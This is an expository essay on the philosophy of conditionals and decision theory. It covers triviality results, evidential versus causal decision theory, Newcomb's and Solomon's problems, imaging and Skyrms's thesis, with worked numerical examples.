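In 1981 Allan Gibbard showed, without using probabilities, that three attractive principles make the indicative equivalent to the material conditional, "not A, or S". Khoo and Mandelkern set out the argument in *Triviality Results and the Relationship between Logical and Natural Languages*. The principles are modus ponens, the rule that "if p, q" is true whenever p logically implies q, and Import-Export, which treats "if p, then if q, r" as equivalent to "if p and q, r". Suppose the referee did not flip the coin. "If the referee did not flip it and did flip it, it landed heads" is true, because a contradiction implies anything. By Import-Export, "if the referee did not flip it, then if the referee flipped it, it landed heads" is also true. Since the referee did not flip it, modus ponens yields "if the referee flipped it, it landed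 heads". By the same reasoning, every conditional with a false antecedent is true.

If indicative conditionals were material conditionals, this would be as bad for EDT as Lewis's result, because the probabilities of material conditionals can add up to more than 1. Khoo and Mandelkern reject Import-Export as a law about the propositions conditionals express. They accept that the matching English sentences seem equivalent, but argue that this supports only a principle about sentences.

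### Conditionals that are neither true nor false

Ernest Adams and Dorothy Edgington avoid Lewis's triviality result by rejecting the first line of his proof, which applies the law of total probability to A → S. They deny that A → S is a proposition, and if it is not one, there is no reason to expect the law to apply to it.

Ciardelli and Ommundsen, in *Probabilities of conditionals*, defend this view with an example of a triviality result. Someone has rolled a fair die and hidden it. The conditional "if the outcome was low (one, two or three), it was a two" has a probability of 1/3, the share of twos among the low outcomes. Given that the outcome was even, the conditional has a probability of 1, and given that it was odd, 0. Even and odd are equally likely, so the law of total probability requires the conditional to have a probability of 1/2. Ciardelli and Ommundsen trust all three judgments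 and conclude that the law does not cover conditionals. Averaging over even and odd gives the wrong answer because it weights them equally, although only one of the three low outcomes is even.

They also have an argument that does not involve probabilities. Alice, Bea and Carla each draw a marble from an urn that holds one red, one blue and one yellow. Alice gets red, Bea gets blue and Carla gets yellow, and each sees only her own. Someone says, "If Carla did not draw yellow, she drew blue." Alice should accept this because she has the red marble, and Bea should reject it because she has the blue one. Neither has made a mistake. If the sentence expressed a proposition, it would have to be true in every situation Alice leaves open and false in every situation Bea leaves open. Both leave open the actual situation, so the proposition would have to be both true and false there.

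Lewis accepted that Adams' position was immune to his proofs, but pointed out that denying that conditionals have truth values is not enough to escape them. The proofs use the laws of probability and make no assumptions about truth, so a follower of Adams must also give up some of those laws. Lewis saw little point in still calling the resulting numbers probabilities. His main complaint, like Sikorski's, was that philosophers would need new rules for "and", "or" and "not" to handle conditionals inside longer sentences, and this is still the main drawback of Adams' position. But Ciardelli and Ommundsen note that other philosophers have derived triviality results from much weaker assumptions about conditionals, and even from assumptions about "might" and "probably", so giving up Stalnaker's thesis would leave much of the problem in place.

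### Meanings that depend on the speaker's evidence

Van Fraassen, and more recently Andrew Bacon, hold that a conditional expresses a proposition, but that which proposition it expresses depends on the speaker's evidence. If so, the third line of Lewis's proof fails. "If the referee flipped the coin, it landed heads" expresses one proposition for a person who knows nothing about the result and another for a person who knows there were no heads, and each proposition can have the right probability for the person expressing it. Lewis conceded in 1986 that his arguments leave this proposal "unscathed".

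He had a different objection, which van Fraassen quotes. If a conditional's meaning is not fixed, "how are disagreements about a conditional possible, or changes of mind?" In van Fraassen's answer, Peter tells Paul that he would die if he jumped, and Paul says that he would not, because he would never jump without a safety net. One is inclined to say "I think so" and the other "I don't think so", and van Fraassen considers that enough disagreement.

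It may not be enough when people assess a single remark. Ciardelli and Ommundsen imagine that Alice guesses, before anyone sees the die, "If the outcome was low, it was a two." The probability that Alice is right is 1/3, and given that the outcome was even, it is 1. But a proposition with a probability of 1/3 can have a probability of at most 2/3 given something with a probability of 1/2. Both answers can be right only if the proposition Alice expressed changes when somebody else later makes a supposition about the die. Ciardelli and Ommundsen call their objection inconclusive, but such a change is a serious drawback in a theory of what people say to one another.

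In Angelika Kratzer's influential analysis, an "if" clause narrows the range of a word such as "must", which is often unspoken. *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* argues that Lewis's result is as much a problem for this analysis as for any other, and that appealing to context is not a plausible solution.

Van Fraassen also argues directly against Lewis's closure assumption, using an example with no "if" in it. Before rolling a die that she knows to be fair, a gambler can have a credence of 5/6 in "it won't land on six, but there is some chance that it will". She cannot reasonably be certain of the whole sentence, because she would then give no credence to a six while believing that it has some chance of coming up. So a rational person can find some claims probable but be unable to conditionalize on them, and van Fraassen thinks conditionals generate more such claims.

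### A different rule for learning

Goldstein and Santorio (2021), in *Probability for epistemic modalities*, keep the link between conditionals and updated credences and give up conditionalization. Their replacement, Hyperconditionalization, agrees with conditionalization for statements without conditionals or words like "might". But under Hyperconditionalization, someone who learns that the die landed on an even number becomes certain that if the outcome was low, it was a two, whereas conditionalization would allow them a credence of at most 2/3.

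The standard argument for conditionalization is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who departs from it. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each of which the agent accepts, that together guarantee a loss. McNamara and Zhang, in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, construct one for the die. The agent begins with a credence of 1/2 in "even" and 1/3 in "if low, two", and will become certain of the conditional on learning "even". Its gains and losses, in dollars, are:

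| Bet | Even, and "if low, two" is true | Even, and "if low, two" is false | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy for $11: pays $25 if even | +14 | +14 | −11 |
| Sell for $10: pays $30 if even and "if low, two" is true | −20 | +10 | +10 |
| On learning "even", buy for $25: pays $30 if "if low, two" is true | +5 | −25 | no bet |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The agent should be happy with each bet when the bookmaker offers it. $10 is a good price for the bet the agent sells, since "even and if low, two" cannot be more probable than "if low, two".

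Someone who thinks that conditionals change their meaning can reply that the words "if low, two" express a new proposition after the agent learns "even". On this view, the bet the agent then buys is on a different proposition from the bet it sold earlier, so the totals in the table are wrong. This reply is not available to an agent for whom the conditional has one fixed meaning.

McNamara and Zhang offer such an agent a different defence. The agent was certain all along that if the outcome was even, then if it was low, it was a two. It therefore thinks it could never lose the last bet, because the bookmaker offers that bet only when the outcome is even. Counted this way, the agent makes a profit of $29 in the middle column. McNamara and Zhang propose that an agent who learns A should set its new credence in B to its old P(A → B|A), and they prove that this rule avoids Dutch books if the agent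 evaluates its betting plans in the same way. The defence seems coherent, but it requires a large concession. The agent must stop trusting modus ponens for conditionals that contain other conditionals, since it is certain that if the outcome was even, then if it was low, it was a two, yet it gives some credence to the outcome's being even and "if low, two" being false.

### What is left for EDT

An evidentialist can calculate V without choosing among these ways of escaping the triviality results, because the formula uses P(S|A), a ratio of the probabilities of ordinary propositions, rather than P(A → S). The results rule out one way of justifying the formula, but they would refute EDT only if the formula depended on that justification.

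Lewis proved the triviality results and rejected EDT, but he did not use the results against it. In a 1981 paper in the same volume, he wrote that noncausal decision theory "needs no further apparatus" once an agent has credences, values and a set of options. He instead raised the ostrich objection that Stalnaker had made in 1972.

The same paper interprets V without using conditionals. V(A) measures how much the agent would like to find out that A. In Newcomb's problem, the better news is that it will take one box. The agent can bring about whichever news it prefers, so the advice is to "make the news you like best". This reading uses conditionalization only for learning ordinary facts about boxes and money, and for those facts Goldstein and Santorio's rule and McNamara and Zhang's rule both agree with the standard one. Triviality has no bearing on whether an agent should care about such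 news, which is the old dispute over Newcomb's problem.

EDT does lose the reading of V(A) as an expectation over facts about what will happen if the agent does A. Van Fraassen's construction can recover something like this reading, since it supplies propositions with the right probabilities for any one agent at any one time. But because it builds these propositions from the agent's credences so that their probabilities match P(S|A), they cannot explain why P(S|A) was the right weight to use.

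This loss might worry an evidentialist. Fusco and Mandelkern think that actual reasoning about decisions essentially involves conditionals, and that a decision theory that ignores them risks becoming "a highly theoretical exercise with little connection to human decision". They are surely right that people deliberate by asking what will happen if they do one thing or another. But an agent can answer simple questions of this kind by the Ramsey test, which requires no conditional propositions and yields the P(S|A) that EDT uses.

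Difficulties begin when the agent uses conditionals as premises. If it is 99% sure that it will take both boxes, it is at least as sure that it will either take both or get nothing. On the equation, the conditional "if it does not take both, it will get nothing" has a probability of only 0.01, even though it seems natural to infer it from that disjunction. Van Fraassen shows that this form of inference is safe when the agent is certain of the premise but can fail badly when the agent merely finds it probable. An evidentialist who deliberates in words needs to know which inferences are safe, and the formula for V does not help with that.

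The way people hear "if" is a more serious problem. Fusco and Mandelkern describe a make of car. Nearly all of the cars have software that prevents crashes and makes the airbag open if there is one. A few have a bug that makes crashes likely and stops the airbag from opening. It is easy to agree that if the car you get crashes, the airbag will open. With invented numbers, suppose that 99% of the cars are sound, that one in 1,000 of these crashes, and that the airbag opens in 99% of their crashes. Half of the faulty cars crash, and the airbag opens in 1% of those crashes. Out of 100,000 cars, about 599 will crash, and the airbag will open in about 103 of those crashes. The conditional probability that the airbag opens given a crash is therefore only about 17%, even though the conditional sounds almost certain.

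Stefan Kaufmann's explanation, as Fusco and Mandelkern present it, is that indicatives have two readings. On the global reading, supposing a crash makes it more likely that the car is faulty, which gives 17%. On the local reading, we keep our present credences about which kind of car it is and ask what a crash would involve for each, which gives 98%. An undecided agent in Newcomb's problem can also use the local reading. If it keeps its credence in each prediction at 0.5 while supposing that it takes one box, then "if I take one box, I will get the million", though still an indicative, has a probability of 0.5. That equals the probability that the million is there, so the agent will prefer both boxes. Fusco and Mandelkern therefore link EDT to the global reading and CDT to the local one, and ask whether the rationality of an act could then depend on context. An evidentialist can avoid that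 outcome by insisting on the reading whose probability is P(S|A), but this uses P(S|A) to select the conditional, and the agent could have used P(S|A) directly.

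## Gibbard and Harper's expected utility from subjunctive conditionals

Lewis's triviality results show that the probability of a conditional differs, in general, from the corresponding conditional probability. In his 1972 letter to Lewis, Stalnaker used this difference by weighting outcomes with the probabilities of conditionals. He first observed that, for any one act A, the probabilities of "if A, B" for different propositions B obey the ordinary laws of probability, so they can serve as weights in an average.

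Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two principles, dominance and the maximization of expected utility. With Stalnaker's weights the conflict disappears, because both principles favour taking both boxes. An agent that has taken both boxes should expect to find the opaque one empty, but Stalnaker saw no reason for the agent to regret its choice, because a different choice would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

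The proposal also covers acts that are partly a cause of an outcome and partly a sign of it. Stalnaker's example is a man deciding whether to smoke who gives equal credence to two explanations of the correlation between smoking and cancer. On the genetic explanation, a disposition to cancer tends to go with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke, and the man cannot independently find out whether he has that temperament. On the causal explanation, smoking sometimes causes cancer.

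To illustrate the proposal, suppose that 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get cancer, and that the man is as likely to smoke as not. If the genetic explanation is right, smoking makes no difference to his risk, which is the average of the two rates, 11%. If the causal explanation is right, his risk depends on whether he smokes.

| | Genetic explanation | Causal explanation | Probability of the conditional |
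|---|---|---|---|
| If he smoked, he would get cancer | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.155 |
| If he did not smoke, he would get cancer | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.065 |

The conditional probabilities of cancer differ by 0.18, but the probabilities of the conditionals differ by only half as much, because the man is only half convinced that smoking is to blame. If smoking is worth 10 to him and avoiding cancer is worth 80, EDT counts 14.4 against smoking and tells him to abstain. Stalnaker's rule counts 7.2 against it and tells him to smoke. (The man's credences are the odd part of the story, since the real evidence overwhelmingly favours the causal explanation.)

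Stalnaker noted that the two components can cancel out. Suppose that people who see a therapist start out more anxious than others, and that therapy reduces their anxiety to the average. Seeing a therapist is then no evidence about how anxious someone will be, so EDT gives no reason to go, whereas under Stalnaker's rule the benefit of therapy counts in favour of going.

### The 1978 theory

The letter is two pages long and does not explain the conditional itself. Harper (2022) recalls in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* that the fuller theory came out of a conference in the spring of 1975, when Gibbard was staying at his house. Harper came home from a talk at which he had brought up Lewis's triviality result and Stalnaker's response to it. He and Gibbard talked that evening, and by the end they had a draft. Harper credits Gibbard far more than himself. They circulated the paper in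 January 1976 and published it in 1978; the 1981 version is a reprint.

They start from the idea that someone facing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if they did it. The expected utility of an act is then:

U(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(A □→ S) × D(A and S)

Gibbard and Harper's expected utility differs from V only in its weights. To evaluate A □→ S, they take the world as it actually is up to the moment of choice, change only what must change inside the agent for it to choose A, and let events follow the laws of nature from there. A □→ S is true if S is true in the resulting world. This reading rules out backtracking, because everything before the choice stays as it was.

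They also assume two logical principles:

- **Modus ponens:** if A and A □→ S are both true, S is true.
- **Conditional excluded middle:** either A □→ S or A □→ not S is true.

Modus ponens and conditional excluded middle together imply that when A is true, A □→ S is true exactly when S is. Suppose that the agent does A. If A □→ S is true, S follows by modus ponens. If A □→ S is false, then A □→ not S is true by conditional excluded middle, and S is false by modus ponens. So an agent that takes both boxes and finds $1,000 has learned that "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,000" was true all along. It has not directly observed what would have happened if it had taken one. Gibbard and Harper used this equivalence to prove what philosophers now call the collapse lemma, which concerns the probability of A □→ S for an agent that learns it is doing A.

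Conditional excluded middle also ensures that the weights for each act add up to 1, provided the states are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. There is then always a fact about which state would obtain, so exactly one of the conditionals is true for each act. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows what goes wrong without this principle. Someone offers, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. The buyer is certain to lose either $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would land, neither "if I bought the bet, I would lose $99" nor "if I bought the bet, I would lose $100" is true, and a buyer who knows this gives each a probability of 0. The bet then has a U of 0, the same as turning it down, so the theory permits buying it despite the certain loss.

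Gallow adds that conditional excluded middle may not be enough to prevent this. Some philosophers accept the principle but hold that "either it would land heads or it would land tails" is true although neither half is, because the facts do not settle which. On their view, the conditionals still have no usable probabilities. U needs the stronger assumption that for each act there is one particular outcome that would follow.

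Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about the logic of subjunctive conditionals, including whether there is a particular way a coin that nobody flips would have landed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* connects the dispute to whether two possible worlds can be equally close to the actual one. Stalnaker's principle, conditional excluded middle, forbids such ties. Lewis allowed them, and he objected to Gibbard and Harper's theory on the grounds that what would happen may be a matter of chance. English gives Stalnaker's side some support. According to Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, conditional excluded middle has recently become more popular because "not" seems to pass through "would". Denying that the coin would land heads if flipped sounds just like saying that it would not land heads if flipped.

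### Newcomb's problem with U

Let q be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. The agent's choice cannot affect the contents of the box, so on Gibbard and Harper's reading the million would be there if the agent took one box exactly when it would be there if the agent took both. Both conditionals therefore have probability q:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = q × $1,000,000

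U(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

| q | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

U is $1,000 higher for taking both boxes, whatever q is. An agent that is nearly sure it will take one box also has a high q, but U is still higher for taking both. The margin is constant only if the agent values money in proportion to its amount. *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* (Dorst 2013) uses values of 0, 10, 100 and 101 for the four payoffs, and the margin then shrinks from 10 to 1 as q rises from 0 to 1.

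These equations have the same form as the ones that follow for EDT from Lewis's assumptions, where the equality of the two probabilities was an absurd consequence of a thesis about indicatives. Gibbard and Harper instead assume the equality, as a premise that the contents of the boxes are counterfactually independent of the choice. They define a state S as causally independent of the choice between A and B if A □→ S and B □→ S are either both true or both false. Without this premise, the formula for U does not determine which choice to make, and most of the early objections are to the premise.

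The premise can hold even if the predictor never makes a mistake. Gibbard and Harper recommend taking both boxes even if the predictor is infallible, by which they mean that it always in fact predicts correctly. Suppose an infallible predictor has foreseen that the agent will take both. "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen that" is then false, because the prediction would have been the same and therefore wrong. This is consistent with the predictor's infallibility, which covers only the choices people actually make, and the agent does not actually take one box.

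### King Solomon's choice

Gibbard and Harper also wanted an example without a device as exotic as Newcomb's predictor. In their story, which *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon’s Problem?* retells, King Solomon wants to sleep with another man's wife. He knows that uncharismatic rulers often do such things and often lose their thrones to revolts, and that both are rare among charismatic rulers. Lack of charisma leads to both the adultery and the revolts, but the adultery does not cause the revolts. Solomon does not know whether he is charismatic.

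Suppose that keeping the throne is worth 100 to Solomon and the woman is worth 10. Half of all kings are charismatic. Of the uncharismatic kings, 90% would send for the woman and 90% will lose their thrones. Of the charismatic kings, 10% would send for her and 10% will lose their thrones. Within each group, kings who send for her are no more likely to lose their thrones than kings who abstain. So 90% of the kings who send for her are uncharismatic, and the overall chance that a king who sends for her will lose his throne is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. For kings who abstain, it is 0.18.

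V(send) = 0.18 × 110 + 0.82 × 10 = 28

V(abstain) = 0.82 × 100 + 0.18 × 0 = 82

Under EDT, Solomon should abstain. To calculate U, he needs the probability that he would lose the throne if he sent for her and the probability that he would lose it if he did not. His charisma is already fixed, so each of these equals his present credence that he will lose the throne, which is 0.5.

U(send) = 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 10 = 60

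U(abstain) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

The difference is 10, the value Solomon places on the woman, and it would be 10 whatever his credence in a revolt. The example counts only what Solomon wants, so it doesn't settle whether he morally ought to send for her. Many people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem find it hard to believe that Solomon can protect his throne by abstaining.

An evidentialist can reply that Solomon can notice he is tempted, and may already learn from the temptation everything about his charisma that he would learn from giving in. His credence in a revolt should then be the same whether or not he gives in, and V agrees with U. But this reply depends on how charisma affects behaviour. If charisma works through self-control instead of desire, giving in is further bad news. The reply also helps less in Newcomb's problem, where the agent knows that the prediction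 matches the choice itself.

### Which "would" sentences are true?

Hunter and Richter (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox*, disputed Gibbard and Harper's analysis the year it appeared. They rejected some of the truth values and probabilities that Gibbard and Harper assign to the conditionals in the calculation. They argued that if those assignments are wrong, U does not adequately represent rational choice.

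Noonan observes in *Two-boxing is irrational* that an undecided agent seems to have every reason to say "if I were to take one box, I would get a million" and "if I were to take both, I would get only a thousand". It would be bizarre for it to say "if I were to take one box, I would get nothing". Yet on Gibbard and Harper's reading, the first two sentences cannot both be true, because one requires the million to be in the box and the other requires it not to be. An agent with q at 0.5 should give each of them a probability of only 0.5, however good the predictor is.

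Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, used backtracking conditionals to defend taking one box. To imagine the agent choosing differently, we have to decide what else to hold fixed. We can keep the prediction and let the predictor make a mistake, or keep the predictor's accuracy and let the prediction vary. On the second, backtracking reading, "if I took one box, I would get the million" has a probability of 0.99 and "if I took both, I would get the million" has a probability of 0.01. Putting these into the formula for U gives the same values as V, so a person can maximize U using only subjunctive conditionals and still take one box.

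Gallow accepts that many of us can hear both readings as true, but replies that causal decision theory was always about conditionals that hold fixed everything except the choice and whatever it influences. These conditionals show an agent what it controls. Brian Skyrms, another founder of causal decision theory, found ordinary subjunctives so ambiguous that he preferred to stipulate what his own conditionals held fixed.

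That seems a good reply to the charge that U gives no definite advice. But it will disappoint anyone who hoped that subjunctive conditionals would explain why causal theorists choose as they do, because the theorist needs a prior idea of causal influence to pick out the right conditionals, much as the evidentialist needed P(S|A) to pick out the right reading of an indicative. Horgan can also still ask why an agent should care about control when agents who follow the other reading tend to end up rich.

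### Reliable in nearby worlds

Dorst attacks the independence premise without relying on a special reading of "would". Philosophers often evaluate A □→ S by checking whether S is true in the nearest possible worlds where A is true. The agent in Newcomb's problem is very confident that the predictor will be right, whatever the agent chooses. Dorst asks how the agent could be so confident if it thought the predictor was wrong in many of the nearby worlds where it faces the same choice, since for all it knows, it is in one of them. So the agent must think that the predictor is right across nearby worlds, including the nearest ones where the agent takes one box and the nearest ones where it takes both.

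If so, "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen one" and "if I took both, the predictor would have foreseen both" are both true. The million is in the box only if the predictor foresaw one, so the box's contents depend counterfactually on the choice. If the predictor is right in every nearby world, Dorst's payoff values give U(one box) = 100 and U(both boxes) = 10. He adds that the choice need not cause the prediction, since the predictor might have calculated the choice from the laws of nature and the earlier state of the world.

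Dorst admits that his case for this kind of reliability rests largely on intuition. Its weak point is the word "nearby", because he assumes that the worlds the agent might be in largely overlap with the worlds near the actual one. That assumption fails under Gibbard and Harper's way of measuring nearness. Suppose the predictor is right in 99 of 100 worlds that the agent might be in. For each of these, the nearest world where the agent chooses differently has the same past and differs only in the choice. The predictor is right in just one of these 100 new worlds. An agent can therefore be 99% sure that the predictor is right, and 99% sure that it would have been wrong if the agent had chosen otherwise.

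Dorst's other argument is a stronger objection to the definition of causal independence. Suppose that today is someone's only chance ever to go to the zoo. The state "a year ago, this person was one year away from going to the zoo" would have held if they went today, but not if they stayed at home. Gibbard and Harper's definition therefore implies that a state of affairs from last year depends causally on today's choice. Dorst concludes that we cannot use conditionals to distinguish causal dependence from other ways in which one fact can settle another.

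He is right about the definition, but the example has little bearing on the boxes. The state "one year away from going to the zoo" is worded as a fact about last year, but part of what it describes is today's visit. The presence of banknotes in the box does not include the choice in this way. Lewis's version of causal decision theory excludes cases like the zoo by using only states that are distinct from the choice in this sense. Schwarz mentions another repair, due to Jordan Howard Sobel, which counts "if A, S" as true only if S would be a causal consequence of A or is the case anyway. Both repairs add a requirement that is not part of the ordinary meaning of "would" sentences.

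Conditionals are still better than the verb "cause" for some purposes. Gallow discusses a case from Brian Hedden in which you want a window broken and someone else's rock is already flying towards it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the first one aside and break the window itself. Your throw would cause the breakage, but the window breaks whatever you do. If a broken window is worth 10 to you and the effort of throwing subtracts 1, U(throw) is 9 and U(do nothing) is 10. A rule that counted all the good each act would cause would recommend the pointless throw. Hedden took such cases to show that a theory built on counterfactuals differs from causal decision theory and is better. Gallow answers that the founders of causal decision theory cared about what an agent's choice influences, and throwing doesn't influence whether the window breaks.

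Dorst leaves causal theorists three options. They can deny that the predictor is reliable across nearby worlds, stop using counterfactuals to express their theory, or keep the counterfactuals and accept that taking one box is sometimes rational. He favours the third. The first option looks more defensible than he allows, because Gibbard and Harper's measure of nearness gives a principled reason for it, but a theorist who chooses it has to justify using that measure instead of Dorst's.

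### Aims that only a subjunctive can state

Noonan lets Gibbard and Harper stipulate their reading of the conditionals, but argues that the conditionals, read that way, still cannot justify taking both boxes. He relies on the principle that an aim that can only be stated with a subjunctive can justify an act only if that aim, together with the agent's beliefs, gives rise to another aim that can be stated without a subjunctive and that the act fulfils.

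His example is a man obsessed with doing better in every deal than his business rival would have done in his place. The man can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly. He believes that his rival would have made $1 million, so his obsession gives him the plain aim of making more than that. This aim rules out the easy deal, but it gives him no reason to prefer one of the other two over the other.

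An agent that has decided to take both boxes aims to get more than it would get by taking one. It believes that the opaque box is empty, and so that it would get nothing by taking one box. Its plain aim is therefore to get more than nothing. But the agent has believed all along that if it takes one box, it will almost certainly get a million, and Noonan thinks that its decision gives it no reason to deny this. (He notes that when the agent becomes certain it will take both, the conditional probability becomes undefined rather than falling.) So the agent must admit that it could also get more than nothing by taking one box. Someone who takes one box doesn't have this problem, because their aim is to get a million.

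Noonan says a defender of two-boxing has to reject his principle and insist that getting more than the agent would have got otherwise is a good enough aim by itself. The defender may have an easier reply. The agent believes that if it took one box, it would get whatever the opaque box holds, so its subjunctive aim gives rise to the aim of getting more money than the opaque box holds. This second aim describes a result without using "would", and taking both boxes is certain to achieve it, while taking one is certain not to. Noonan could object that nobody who cares only about money wants this for its own sake, since getting $1,000 and an empty box achieves it and getting a million dollars alone does not. But nobody who cares only about money wants to beat a rival's hypothetical earnings for its own sake either, and Noonan allows that aim to justify turning down the easy deal.

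## How to assign a probability to a subjunctive conditional

In Newcomb's problem, the probabilities that U needs are easy to find, because the choice does not affect what is in the opaque box. Few decisions are like this. A patient considering an operation needs the probability that she would recover if she had it. Hospital records show the share of past patients who recovered after the operation, but if surgeons mostly operate on strong patients, that share overstates her chance of recovery.

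The probability of a subjunctive conditional can't in general be the conditional probability P(S|A), because U would then be the same as V. Schwarz gives an example in *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance* where the two probabilities differ greatly. He is confident that if the government had not bailed out the banks, some of them would have gone bankrupt. But he doubts that some of them went bankrupt if the government in fact did not bail them out and only made everyone believe that it did.

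### Lewis's conditionals about chances

Lewis objected to Gibbard and Harper's theory because he thought there is no fact about how an unflipped fair coin would have landed. He solved this by putting the chance in the conditional's consequent. "If I flipped it, it would have a 0.5 chance of landing heads" seems true even if neither "if I flipped it, it would land heads" nor the matching sentence about tails is true. A chance here is an objective probability that depends on the coin and its surroundings, not on anyone's credences.

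This method handles the bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If the buyer took the bet, there would be a 0.5 chance of losing $99 and a 0.5 chance of losing $100, so buying it has a value of −$99.50. A buyer who is unsure how the coin is biased calculates the value for each possible bias and averages these values, weighted by their credence in each bias. Gallow proves that when all the chances are 0 or 1, this method gives the same results as Gibbard and Harper's, provided that the outcomes cover everything the agent cares about.

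The repair requires a fact about what the chances would be, and Lewis assumed there is one, "not without misgivings". James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, gives a case in which there seems to be no such fact. Suppose you had one more child than you ever actually have. What is the chance that she would become a dentist? Joyce answers that the actual facts make no figure reasonable. He requires only that the weight for an outcome be at least the expected chance that it happens and at most 1 minus the expected chance that it does not. If there is no fact about the chance, this allows any weight from 0 to 1.

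Hedden, who invented the example of the two rocks, thinks that anyone who doubts there is a fact about the outcome should also doubt there is a fact about the chance. That seems right in the dentist example but is less convincing for a coin, whose chance of landing heads depends on its shape and on how people flip coins.

### Imaging

Joyce and Jordan Howard Sobel state causal decision theory using imaging, which supposes that A is true by moving credence between possible worlds. For an undecided agent in Newcomb's problem, facing a predictor that is right 99% of the time, four kinds of world matter, and we can treat each kind as a single world.

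| World | Credence now | After conditioning on "one box" | After imaging on "one box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, million not there | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, million not there | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

To condition on taking one box, the agent discards the bottom two worlds and scales up the top two until they add up to 1. To image on taking one box, it keeps all the probability and moves it:

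1. For each world where it takes both boxes, it finds the nearest world where it takes one. If near worlds share the same past, as Gibbard and Harper require, this is the world with the same box contents.
2. It moves the 0.005 from the third world to the first, which then has 0.5.
3. It moves the 0.495 from the fourth world to the second, which then also has 0.5.

The million has a probability of 0.99 under conditioning, which is its weight in V, and 0.5 under imaging, which is its weight in U. When every world has a single nearest world where A is true, the probability of S after imaging on A equals the probability of A □→ S on Stalnaker's theory.

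Peter Gärdenfors's more general version of imaging, which Lewis endorsed, can split a world's probability among several others. For example, half the probability of a world where nobody flips the coin can go to a world where it lands heads and half to one where it lands tails. Heads then gets a weight of 0.5 even if there is no fact about how the coin would have landed.

However, imaging does not by itself specify where the probability goes. Schwarz points out that if we split each world's probability among the A-worlds in proportion to the agent's present credences in them, imaging gives the same result as conditioning. In the table, 99% of the probability from the bottom two worlds would go to the first world, and the agent would take one box. So imaging alone cannot explain why an agent should take both boxes. The explanation also needs the requirement that near worlds share the same past.

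### Skyrms's thesis

Another option is to split each world's probability according to the chances in that world. The imaged probability of S is then the agent's expectation of the chance of S given A. Skyrms proposed this expectation as the value of a subjunctive conditional, and philosophers now call the proposal Skyrms's thesis:

P(A □→ S) = the sum, over all possible values x, of x × P(Ch(S|A) = x)

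Ch(S|A) is the chance of S given A, usually at a time just before A would have happened. In *Counterfactual Probability*, Schultheis considers someone who thinks an unflipped coin's chance of heads was equally likely to be 30% or 60%, and asks how confident they should be that it would have landed heads if flipped. The natural answer is the average, 45%, and the thesis gives the same answer.

Fusco, in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, has an example in which the two kinds of conditional get different probabilities. Coins A and B come from the same factory and have the same bias. Either both have a 0.9 chance of landing heads or both have a 0.1 chance, and you think these equally likely. The flips do not influence each other. For the indicative "if A lands heads, B will land heads", Stalnaker's thesis gives:

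P(both land heads) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

P(A lands heads) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

P(B lands heads|A lands heads) = 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82

For the subjunctive "if A landed heads, B would land heads", we need the chance that B lands heads given that A does. This is 0.9 on one hypothesis and 0.1 on the other, since A has no influence on B. The conditional's probability is the average, 0.5.

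The indicative is more probable because A's landing heads is evidence that both coins favour heads. In Fusco's terms, EDT uses a ratio of expectations and CDT uses the expectation of a ratio. EDT averages over the two biases before dividing, so A's result counts as evidence about the bias. CDT divides for each bias and then averages, so your credences in the two biases stay at 0.5.

Fusco connects the two figures to bets. Suppose a buyer offers you $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if B lands heads, and you will return the $60 if A does not come up heads. If someone is going to flip A, you should refuse, because you will owe $82 on average whenever A lands heads. If you are holding A and can place it on the table heads up, you should accept, because you will owe only $50 on average.

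An evidentialist can agree with both pieces of advice. Placing a coin heads up is no evidence about its bias, so the probability that B lands heads, given that *you placed* A heads up, is 0.5. The example therefore distinguishes the two kinds of conditional, but EDT and CDT give the same advice in it. They can disagree only if the act is evidence of something it does not influence, as taking one box is in Newcomb's problem.

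### Triviality for subjunctives

Schultheis proves that Skyrms's thesis leads to a triviality result when someone gives some credence to A □→ S and some to its negation. This result is separate from Lewis's 1976 proof, which was about conditionals whose probability equals P(S|A).

1. By Skyrms's thesis, anyone who is certain of A □→ S must be certain that the chance of S given A was 1. Anyone who is certain that A □→ S is false must be certain that this chance was 0.
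2. If conditionalizing a rational credence function always produces another rational one, step 1 also applies after learning A □→ S or its negation. So the probability that the chance was 1 is 1 given A □→ S, and 0 given its negation.
3. By the law of total probability, the probability that the chance was 1 is therefore 1 × P(A □→ S) + 0 × P(not A □→ S), or simply P(A □→ S).
4. By Skyrms's thesis again, P(A □→ S) is also the expected chance. So the expected chance equals the probability that the chance was 1. This is possible only if the person gives no credence to any chance between 0 and 1.

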